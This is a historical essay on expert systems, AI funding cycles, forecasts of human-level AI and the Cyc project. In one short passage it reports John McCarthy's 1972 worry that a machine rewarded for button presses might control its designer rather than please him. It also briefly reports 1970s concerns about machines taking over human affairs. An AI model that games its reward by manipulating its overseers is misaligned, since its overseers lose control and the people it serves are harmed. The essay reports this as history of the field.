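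Digital had already tried and failed three times to automate the job. Bobrow and colleagues blame this at least partly on conventional programming, which made it hard to add new knowledge or see how one part of the program affected another. The comparison with R1 is useful evidence for keeping knowledge in explicit rules, because the company and the task were the same. But it is not a controlled comparison, since R1 also had a different team and the benefit of three earlier failures.

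R1's first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By 1986 the program had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. Slightly under half of the new rules corrected or refined what R1 already did. Another 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables and floor space. The knowledge base therefore grew largely because of changes in the business, which would have required new rules even if the original ones had been perfect.

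Digital almost canceled R1 three times. Bobrow and colleagues blamed the word "expert", which led people at the company to expect a finished specialist, while the prototype still made mistakes, as any new employee would. By 1986, it configured more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. It was faster and more accurate than the technical editors who had done the work before, and they could spend their time on more interesting problems.

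### How much money it saved

The usual estimate is that R1 was saving Digital $40 million a year by 1986. It comes from a textbook passage, quoted by Muehlhauser, that does not explain the calculation. R1 probably saved money in two ways. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so fewer missing parts meant earlier payment. R1's designs were also more uniform than the editors', which allowed the factory to adjust its methods.

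The textbook's figure can be roughly checked against a claim Bobrow and colleagues had heard, that the program repaid its development cost every few months. If a person-year cost $100,000 to $200,000, 50 person-years would cost $5 million to $10 million. Recovering that every three months would mean saving $20 million to $40 million a year, so the textbook's figure is plausible, though perhaps toward the high end. The check is weak because both claims probably came from Digital, and the result depends heavily on what the company would have spent on another solution.

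R1 was also expensive to maintain. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that maintenance cost $2.7 million a year in 1987, because Digital's products kept changing. The expense was well worth it for savings of $40 million, but a company that saved $2 million from a program with similar maintenance costs would have lost money.

### An industry grows around the rules

R1 helped persuade other companies to try expert systems. By 1988, according to the same textbook, Digital had 40 in use and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with another 500 in development. DuPont's systems were saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each, which was a respectable return on a small program but far less than R1's.

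According to the textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This total includes robots, vision systems and specialized computers as well as expert systems, so it is a poor measure of how much companies paid for expert systems alone. Many of the new firms sold tools for building expert systems rather than finished systems. Feigenbaum was involved in two of these firms, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

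In 1984 *Fortune* called expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering", but reported that many computer scientists thought the enthusiasm was excessive. Minsky and Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale, told the magazine that the programs relied mostly on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. *Fortune* expected expert systems to improve on human experts in very few, very specialized tasks. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, had told the magazine that researchers used to exaggerate because money was scarce. He now feared that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then disappointment. Senior researchers discussed the same worry at a 1984 panel on a possible "AI winter".

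Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs, and the *Fortune* articles support his conclusion. The 1982 article opened with the prospect of "genuine intelligence" in a computer, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

### Two government programs with wider aims

Government plans fit this description less well. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers. Its planners wanted machines with many processors working in parallel, designed for logical inference instead of arithmetic. They wanted these machines to eventually use ordinary language, speech and pictures. This goal was much broader than reproducing a lung specialist's rules, and the project's reliance on logic made it closer to McCarthy's approach than to MYCIN's.

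Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that computers able to reason with knowledge would become a source of national wealth and that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan. To their readers, the success of a few expert systems looked like the first sign of a change in the whole economy. The record of DENDRAL, MYCIN or R1 could not support a claim that large, even though the claim did not depend on machines as intelligent as people.

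Other governments and companies responded quickly. American firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, that combined AI with work on chips and on how people use computers. Britain restored some of the money it had cut after Lighthill's report. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing program, which had three military projects. They were an assistant for fighter pilots, systems to help commanders manage battles, and a self-driving vehicle. The program also paid for research on vision, speech, language and expert systems. A self-driving vehicle has to perceive its surroundings and act in time, so this program too went well beyond stored expertise.

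At the 2018 meeting, Feigenbaum said DARPA had used the Japanese project as an "excuse" to get more money and continue its long-running support for AI. He said the program had two themes: parallel computing, which "didn't work out too well," and moving expert systems into military use. His account fits the timing, although he had benefited from the money and co-written the book that raised the alarm about the Japanese project.

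Japan's project had produced working parallel computers for logical inference by the time it ended in the early 1990s, but they found little use outside the project, partly because ordinary processors had improved so quickly. Strategic Computing seems to have had more success with at least one application, a logistics program. Brian McCune, who built military systems in the 1980s, recalled officials saying in 1989 that this program alone had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. He gives no calculation to support this, and the claim concerns logistics rather than the promised machines that could see, drive and converse.

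### What the builders were learning

Bobrow and two colleagues at Xerox, where all three had built expert systems, wrote their 1986 review near the height of the boom. They wanted to correct "unrealistic expectations" without giving up on the technology. They complained that people used "expert system" as "a buzzword for funding" and that vendors sometimes overstated the power of their tools and understated the work of building something useful with them.

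They recommended choosing a task that takes an expert an hour or two. A task of a few minutes probably has a simpler solution, and one that takes much longer usually requires too much knowledge. The task should be routine, with plenty of past cases and an expert who has the time and patience to explain them. They also warned builders to avoid problems that required much common sense, which they called a "tar pit", or an understanding of English, complicated spatial relations, complex causes or human intentions. A general intelligence would need to handle almost all of these, but the success of expert systems depended on avoiding them.

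Bobrow and colleagues did not dismiss broader research. They distinguished programs like MYCIN from "high-road" systems, which reason from the basic principles of a subject and can use the same knowledge for several purposes. The long-term aim was for high-road systems to apply general principles and common sense across domains. In 1986 these systems were usually too slow for practical use, so work on them continued in the laboratory while companies bought more specialized programs.

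Some of the practical lessons had little to do with knowledge. The Dipmeter Advisor, built by the oil-services company Schlumberger, interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilted around a well. Its user interface took up 42 percent of its memory, its knowledge base 22 percent, and its inference engine 8 percent. Memory is a crude measure of effort or importance, but the figures help explain why a convincing prototype could still be far from a product. The builders also learned late that the expert they had relied on worked very differently from other experts in the field.

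A knowledge base could also lose its value quickly. Xerox spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a computer disk unit whose repairs took up 30 to 50 percent of a repair group's resources. The project then paused for another three months, while the company replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board. Technicians could then simply swap the board, so the program had little left to diagnose.

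Teknowledge evidently drew a similar conclusion. Its salespeople used to end their presentations with a slide that read "Knowledge engineering is more than software engineering." By 1986 they had added "(But not much more.)" to the slide.

### Why the market fell

In the late 1980s and early 1990s the market for expert-system tools shrank. Makers of specialized AI computers lost customers to cheaper general-purpose workstations, and many of the software companies sold themselves or moved into other businesses. The pioneers who met in 2018, some thirty years later, still disagreed about the reasons. Several had founded these companies, so they had an interest in blaming managers or customers instead of the technology.

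Brad Allen of Inference, which sold expert-system tools, thought early sales had misled everyone. Inference was bringing in a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped. But much of the demand came from the federal government and research departments that wanted to try the technology, and it faded once they had. Feigenbaum described the same problem at Shell. When he tried to move IntelliCorp's product from the research group into the main computing department, the manager there thought he was crazy.

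Paul Harmon, who had followed the industry as a newsletter editor, argued that there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. Most of the others disagreed, and they could point to programs that paid for themselves. Teknowledge built one for General Motors' finance arm to look for fraud in car dealers' accounts. During testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. The developers then ran the program on the dealer's old books and found that it would have caught the problem about a year before the bankruptcy. A few such cases do not refute Harmon, because his point was about how many companies had such problems and could afford to solve them this way.

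Feigenbaum's explanation follows closely from his own knowledge principle, which holds that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge. If that is true, a company that sells an inference engine leaves its customers with the hardest part of the job. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, what message to take back to America about expert systems, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said. His explanation is persuasive about the tool companies, and it suggests that they had ignored the knowledge principle in their own business plans. But it is incomplete, since firms that sold finished applications also had trouble growing.

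Companies kept using the methods after the market fell. The tool maker Inference moved into customer relations software, and others sold "business rules" systems that applied a company's existing procedures. These were easier to build because the rules were already in manuals. In the mid-1980s, some employees of the database company Oracle had attended Feigenbaum's day-long class on expert systems. He recalled that by the afternoon coffee break they were asking, "Is that all you guys have?" They told him they could put it inside their own product.

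## What researchers said about human-level AI after 1970

The researchers who built and sold expert systems made many promises in the 1970s and 1980s, but few about machines that would match people. The small number is easy to misread, because a researcher could expect human-level AI within his lifetime and call it the goal of his work without ever publishing a date. What researchers believed, what they aimed for and what dates they published are separate questions with different evidence.

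### A poll of 67 computer scientists

The best evidence of what researchers believed is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article for *Nature*. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie's article showed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser found the figures in a conference paper from the same year. About 27 percent of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

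More than a quarter therefore expected human-level AI by 1992, and nearly three in five by 2022. Minsky had predicted in 1967 that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation, which points to the 1990s. Five years later, a sizeable minority of his colleagues shared this view.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the median answer was fifty years, while almost all later surveys had medians of thirty to forty. She concluded that researchers had soon moved from the extreme optimism of the early days to something like modern views. The contrast with later surveys may be smaller than it looks, because the form apparently offered only five choices, and someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have had to tick 50. If the middle group's actual expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42. It is also unclear how much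 researchers' views had changed, because the famous early dates came from a few leaders speaking in public, and nobody had polled the rest of the field in the 1960s.

The poll is poorly documented. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Michie wrote little about the method and did not make clear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's archival study, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), shows that Michie had given the same questionnaire to participants at a meeting that June, which largely settles whether he ran it. It is still not known how he chose the 67 people, how many of them worked on AI itself, or how many others he asked. By Grace's count, 63 answered the question about human-level intelligence, and nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were.

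Most respondents thought that achieving human-level AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

Michie gave no date of his own and wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and could only "record samples of subjective opinion." He was more hopeful about a smaller goal, a program that could make plans, look for the information it needed, recover when a plan failed and learn from the results. The computer that guided Apollo to the moon did not qualify, because programmers had given it a routine for every probable situation. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or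 the front door locked. He believed complete systems of this kind, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off, but he called the time it would then take to reach nearly human performance "a topic for separate consideration."

### The meeting on Lake Como

Michie had first used the questionnaire at a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence, which the Rockefeller Foundation hosted at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Ten men attended. Nine came from AI research and the computer industry, including McCarthy and Cordell Green, who had supervised ARPA's AI projects. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a layman. Michie gave each participant two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last.

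According to Powell, the group discussed several dangers. People might lose freedom as machines took over decisions, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automated networks might run cities without regard for human values. Political "megalomaniacs" might use the technology, democratic governments might use it to watch and coerce their citizens, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. The group suggested remedies such as government monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could explain other programs. But in the conclusion they signed, they agreed that machine intelligence needed more time to develop and did not commit anyone to further work. Michie later tried and failed three times to arrange a second conference in Greece.

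McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour also doubted that the time was right. Powell considers such claims disingenuous, since the participants had just spent several days speculating. She attributes their caution partly to fears about funding. There is some evidence of this in Michie's case. In April 1971 he had planned a meeting about threats such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time the group met, he knew that Lighthill's report was likely to hurt his funding, and the group's list of risks now came with a roughly equal list of benefits. The timing is suggestive, but Powell found no document in which Michie gives funding as his reason.

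Her charge is less convincing against McCarthy, who had taken the same position in a letter to Michie that April. He wrote that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries. They might take five years or five hundred. He thought people could wait until they understood more before deciding how to use such programs, and that the programs could help work out the consequences of each choice.

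McCarthy did see one danger, in systems that improved themselves without people understanding the improvements. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might succeed more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. McCarthy thought the research of the time was too primitive for this to matter yet. His case for waiting does not fit well with his own forecast range. If human-level AI might be only five years away, people who waited until they understood it might have had very little time to decide anything.

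### Ranges and goals without dates

In 1974 McCarthy explained more fully why he would not give a date for human-level AI. He described the ultimate practical goal of AI as a program with all the intellectual capabilities of a person, and more if possible. He wrote that nobody could estimate how far off this was, because researchers almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs before they could work out what programs to write.

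McCarthy repeated his range to a journalist in 1977 and said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. A 1978 article reported that he expected domestic robots in five to 500 years. Muehlhauser could not find the range in any source before 1977 and was unsure how long McCarthy had held this view. The 1972 letter shows that he held it by then, but his earlier expectations may have been quite different. Moravec, one of his students, later claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

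McCarthy did not say which parts of the range he thought most likely, so it is consistent with both optimistic and skeptical forecasts. If he considered a wait of 5 to 10 years as likely as one of 50 to 100, he would have given human-level AI about a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 50, close to the results of Michie's poll. If he considered every year in the range equally likely, the chances would be only about 3 percent and 9 percent.

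By 1981 Minsky was also using a version of McCarthy's range. Asia Times' *The NSA does the 1980s* (2014) describes an interview from the 1980s in which he expected machines "very similar to us" in "less than five centuries." That sets an outer limit but could mean ten years or four hundred. It differs greatly from his 1967 forecast of a single generation, although the two do not strictly contradict each other.

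Leading researchers continued to name general intelligence as a goal after they stopped predicting when it would be achieved. Minsky and Papert still named it as their goal in 1971, as did McCarthy in 1974. Feigenbaum's long-range goal of a computer that could act on vague requests was less ambitious but still well beyond any expert system, and he gave no date for it in his 1977 essay.

### Moravec's estimates from computing power

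Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, was an exception. He became convinced that AI researchers lacked computing power more than ideas, and he could measure computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

He started with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers, and treated what it carries as a picture with a million points. Near the retina, a thin layer of nerve cells performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as finding edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so Moravec assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one. It was therefore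 too slow by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the visual system computes about as intensively as the layers near the retina, which scientists understood much better.

Moravec used the falling price of transistors to estimate when computers could match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he first wrote up the argument in 1974, when he put the power of the whole brain at a trillion operations a second, a million times that of the computers he used. Transistor prices had been falling by a factor of 100 every decade. He thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could link a million cheap processors and reach a trillion operations a second in about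 ten years, for a few billion dollars. That cost is consistent with his trend. A PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars new, so a million of them would have cost $500 billion, and a decade of falling prices would have reduced that to $5 billion.

His later estimates assumed much less money:

| When | Power needed (operations a second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked processors, with Apollo-scale funding | In about 10 years |
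| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Most of the delay in his forecast between 1974 and the mid-1980s came from assuming a smaller budget. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 100 each decade, a tenfold increase in the computing power required adds only five years, while reducing the budget from $5 billion to $10,000 adds about 28. Together they move the date from 1984 to about 2018, close to the forecast he actually made. He still expected computers to improve at about the same rate, but he had given up hope that anyone would pay to reach the goal early.

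In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, doubted that existing ideas would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought computers of the day might achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own numbers, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if speed were the only problem, Moravec should have been able to show a computer fully analyzing one picture, however slowly.

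This is a strong reply to Moravec's claim that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which McCarthy called "simply false." It is less effective against Moravec's argument that faster machines would let researchers try competing schemes and learn from the results, because someone who waits two days for each picture can't run many experiments. McCarthy acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. The two men agreed that more power would help, but disagreed about whether the ideas would come soon after it. Moravec's dates are for hardware, and they apply to human-level AI only if the programs are ready at about the same time.

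### How many forecasts there were

Only three of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined were made between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and the third was by David Waltz, an AI scientist who published an essay in 1988 on the prospects for building truly intelligent machines. All three extrapolated trends in computing power to the point where machines would match the brain's estimated computing power. Muehlhauser saw little connection between these forecasts and the excitement about expert systems.

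The count of two forecasts would be higher if it included each version of Moravec's argument separately. As late as 1978, he wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) that the gap in power could be closed in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade." The collection also leaves out the dates that Lenat and Feigenbaum later gave for Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense.

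Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had close ties to some of the forecasters, assembled the collection. Muehlhauser warns that they may have found the forecasts that were easiest for them to find, and that a search among machine-learning researchers might have produced a rather different set. He sorted the 65 forecasts into four groups: 5 by the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 by a circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75. The last group probably has 19 forecasts instead of 29, because he also says that the first three groups, which contain 46, make up about 70 percent of the collection, and that is right if the total is 65.

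The slip does not affect the count for 1971 to 1992, but that count is only three. The early AI scientists made five forecasts from 1956 to 1970, and at the same rate they would have made about seven in the next 22 years. The difference is so small that a few missing forecasts could explain the apparent decline. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that were not in the collection, though he does not say what years they came from. But the field had grown a great deal by the 1980s, so even a constant rate would have meant far fewer forecasts per researcher.

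### The 1984 warning

By the summer of 1984, companies were investing heavily in expert systems, and some older researchers were worried. That year's national AI conference, in Austin, Texas, included a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that panel. Drew McDermott of Yale moderated, and the panelists included John McDermott, who had led the work on R1.

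Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles and Japan's Fifth Generation project had failed, every startup had closed, and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid any mention of AI. Some people were calling this scenario an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public."

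Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and that he had replied he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought he might not manage it in fifty. He expected large companies to set up AI groups with poorly trained staff, become disappointed and complain to senior officials in Washington. He was even more concerned that young researchers would forget the original goal and think a doctorate meant "building another expert system." When someone asked whether AI would succeed commercially in the next ten to fifteen years, Schank distinguished its useful by-products from AI itself, which he said "means that you are going to make machines intelligent."

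The other panelists were calmer. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against the field. He thought that if a program helped less than they had hoped, they would probably just become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted many failures and a shakeout among companies, but enough successes to keep the government interested. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected at most an "AI dusk", which he thought might be good for research. Drew McDermott's scenario came partly true a few years later, when the market for expert-system tools fell.

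The encyclopedia article *AI winter* attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel and does not speak in the transcript. The article also overstates how much the panel agreed, since several panelists disagreed about whether there was much danger. They argued mostly about money, customers and training. No panelist gave a date for human-level AI, and nobody in the audience asked for one.

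### Why researchers gave so few dates

Embarrassment about the old forecasts surely played some part. Muehlhauser concludes that many experts had learned from the failure of early optimism, as Schank's confession illustrates. But researchers who were embarrassed about general AI could still confidently predict other things, as Feigenbaum did in 1975 when he gave five-year dates for particular programs. Embarrassment is also a poor explanation for McCarthy, who talked about timing quite readily and gave the same technical reason for refusing to narrow his range.

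The effect of funding is harder to judge, because it could have encouraged researchers either to avoid forecasts or to exaggerate. A sponsor who wanted a working program in five years had little reason to care about a forecast for the next century. In 1978 Moravec wrote that his colleagues had swept the shortage of computing power "under the rug", partly because they feared that AI would look impractical and lose funding. But Winston remembered researchers exaggerating when money was scarce, and an encouraging date might have helped them get it. Sponsors probably influenced what researchers wrote in grant proposals more than what they said in essays and interviews, where long-range dates were also rare.

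Real uncertainty best explains why some researchers gave dates for human-level AI and others didn't. Moravec and Waltz thought progress depended on computing power, which followed a trend they could extend. McCarthy thought it depended on discoveries, which followed no such trend. Feigenbaum thought it depended on knowledge, but in the 1970s nobody had a good estimate of how much knowledge a general intelligence would need or how fast people could supply it.

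Uncertainty does not explain the change since the 1960s, because Simon, Good and Minsky knew even less when they made their forecasts. By the mid-1970s, researchers had also seen how badly such forecasts could turn out, and some had seen promising methods fail. Danny Hillis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", and the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. The failures of the 1960s could therefore have made researchers both more embarrassed and more realistic, and readers can rarely separate these two effects using the surviving statements.

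The silence may also be partly because researchers didn't publish everything they said. Chandrasekaran told the Austin panel that only five years earlier, researchers had still been saying they would "clone the human mind." If he was right, researchers were making bold claims in conversation around 1979, when almost none appeared in print. Michie's poll also suggests a gap between what researchers believed and what they published, since most of the people who answered the question expected human-level AI within fifty years but very few published a date. Muehlhauser found no other poll on the question until 2005, so nobody knows how many of them still expected it by the time expert systems became a business.

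## Trying to reach general intelligence by adding knowledge

By 1987 Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of programs that did one thing well, was planning for a machine with as much knowledge as a person. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum described how to build one and roughly how long each stage would take. They still held to the knowledge principle, but they had come to think that expert systems were stuck at two limits that only much broader knowledge would overcome.

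### Where expert systems got stuck

One limit was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow work of getting what experts know into a program. Feigenbaum reported that even in the small PUFF project, the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps and contradictions in the rules, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from what he had said. On harder subjects, experts and engineers could spend years or even decades on the work, according to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023).

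The other limit was brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail badly just outside its domain, usually without warning. In McCarthy's example, MYCIN was given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines and recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy conceded that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea too. Brittleness was therefore tolerable in a program that advised doctors but would be dangerous in one that worked alone.

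Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of someone accidentally drilling a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. A typical factory scheduling program could not work this out, because its builders had described each machine at only one level of detail, deliberately leaving out the rest to make the program efficient.

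An engineer could add a rule about holes in base plates, but someone would have to foresee every such accident, which would make the bottleneck worse. To avoid this, some researchers wrote programs that learned rules from data, while Lenat tried to supply the general knowledge that people use when their rules don't cover a case.

### Meta-DENDRAL

The DENDRAL group began working on machine learning early. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described an unfinished program called Meta-DENDRAL. It started with many known structures and their spectra and looked for the kind of rules DENDRAL applied, which described how molecules break.

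By 1977 the program worked in three stages. The first, INTSUM, interprets the data by looking for every way a molecule could have broken to produce each peak. There is often more than one. The 1971 report gives the example of a sulfur atom with a two-carbon chain on one side and a four-carbon chain on the other. The molecule has a mass of 118, so a peak at 103 means it lost a methyl group, which has a mass of 15. But there is a methyl group at each end, and the spectrum does not show which one broke off. For this molecule, an early version of the program found 13 explanations for 11 peaks. INTSUM then adds up the evidence for each kind of break across all the molecules, so breaks that explain peaks in many of them stand out from those that happened to fit only one.

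RULEGEN, the second stage, generates rules by heuristic search. It starts with the most general rule possible, which is in effect that any bond can break. It then adds details about the surrounding atoms one step at a time. It might go from "any bond" to "any bond next to a sulfur atom", and then specify what is on the other side of the bond. RULEGEN drops a line of search when there is no evidence for it, and stops adding details when a rule would cover too few molecules.

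RULEGEN uses only evidence in a rule's favor, so the third stage, RULEMOD, also uses evidence against it. RULEMOD removes redundant rules and merges those based on the same evidence. It makes some rules more specific to exclude cases where they fail, and makes others more general where the supporting evidence allows.

In some tests, Meta-DENDRAL recreated rules that the group had previously obtained from chemists. A harder test used a family of complex ringed molecules whose behavior chemists had not fully worked out, so there was no complete set of rules to reproduce. The program found a set of rules for each subfamily. Experts judged the rules excellent, and the group published them in a major chemistry journal in 1976. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts Meta-DENDRAL among the first important machine-learning systems.

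Meta-DENDRAL still relied on people for its basic concepts. Buchanan and colleagues had given it a fixed way to represent molecules and a fixed list of basic processes, and it could not invent new ones. Later learning programs had a similar weakness. Dhar says the bottleneck in expert systems pushed AI toward machine learning in the late 1980s and 1990s, but people then had to spend much of their time choosing the features that described the data. Meta-DENDRAL eased the bottleneck in a domain where chemists had already done that work. It did not reduce brittleness, because a program that learns its rules about mass spectra is as narrow as one that gets them from a chemist.

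### Why Lenat stopped working on learning

Lenat had spent about ten years on programs meant to make discoveries. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for exploring them, and had no particular goal. It produced hundreds of surprises. Its successor, Eurisko, used several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen domains. Both programs eventually stopped finding much of interest.

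Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs knew too little to keep learning. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that starts with little knowledge learns slowly. He and Feigenbaum compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. The diagnosis was plausible, but Lenat had not tested it by giving Eurisko a much larger body of knowledge to start from. Building that body of knowledge became his next project.

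Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) hoped that one large knowledge base would let a program fall back on general knowledge when it met something unexpected. They also hoped the knowledge base would become easier to extend as it grew, because a new entry would usually resemble an old one that someone could copy and edit.

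### The breadth hypothesis

Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this hope into a general claim. According to their breadth hypothesis, intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, compare the current to water and look for leaks, turn the device off and on, or remember the last time his car broke down.

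This was a notable change for Feigenbaum, and the authors knew it. They asked whether they, "of all people," were recommending general methods and broad knowledge. They answered yes, but said that most of a program's power would still come from specific expertise, and that general knowledge would matter when that expertise ran out.

The hypothesis was also relevant to the old idea of building a general problem solver out of many specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this could not work unless the specialists shared a great deal of common sense, because each expert system simplified the world to suit its own task. One might treat time as a list of shifts and another as a series of test results, so their knowledge could not easily be combined. Connecting wider domains would take more knowledge.

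Their best evidence came from language. After "Mary saw a dog in the window", a reader takes "She wanted it" to refer to the dog and "She smashed it" to refer to the window. The reader relies on knowledge of the world, as in Charniak's birthday story. A researcher could supply that knowledge for any one text, but the next text would need more. Such examples are strong evidence that understanding language takes broad knowledge, but much weaker evidence that people have to write that knowledge down for the machine.

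Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle, which was why they called it a hypothesis.

### A million things and two decades

They planned three stages. People would first build a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once it held enough knowledge, the program could learn faster by reading, with less help from people. When the program reached the limits of human knowledge, it would have to make its own discoveries.

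The plan was practical only if common sense consisted of a fairly small amount of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that it required under a million frames, or structured entries about a concept, and that entering them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They cited three estimates near a million. Cyc's team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. Minsky assumed that a person stores four new items an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 in 200,000 hours. A Japanese dictionary project expected one frame for each of 200,000 words, in each of a few languages.

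The agreement between the estimates is only limited support for them, because one counted encyclopedia frames, another memories and another dictionary entries. The numbers behind them were also guesses. If Minsky had assumed forty items an hour instead of four, his answer would have been eight million. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that estimates based on the number of brain cells were much higher, but set them aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They thought the way to settle the question was to build the knowledge base and see how large it became.

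They expected hand entry and learning by reading to take about a decade each, "culminating in a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge." Counting from Cyc's start in 1984, that meant about 2004. They called the evidence for the knowledge principle "overwhelming", but the evidence that they could carry out the program before 2000 only "suggestive". Broad knowledge is not quite the same as the ability to do any intellectual work. Even so, two leaders of the knowledge-based approach were again pursuing general intelligence and giving dates for it. McCarthy, who also wanted machines to have common sense, had declined to give a date.

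Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) gave a more precise date. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, to about 50 million. At roughly that point, he expected it to become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly on its own and from online texts than for people to keep entering knowledge. He had always scheduled this crossover for ten years after the project's start, so he gave September 1, 1994 as a "tongue-in-cheek" answer to the question in his title.

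### Writing down what everyone knows

Lenat's team worked through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, collecting both the facts in them and the knowledge the writer had assumed readers already had. An article on coke, the fuel made from coal, says that people use it to extract metal from ore, but omits that the metal must be worth more than the coke and ore together, because any adult can see that nobody would bother otherwise. The team entered that fact, then generalized it to all industrial processes.

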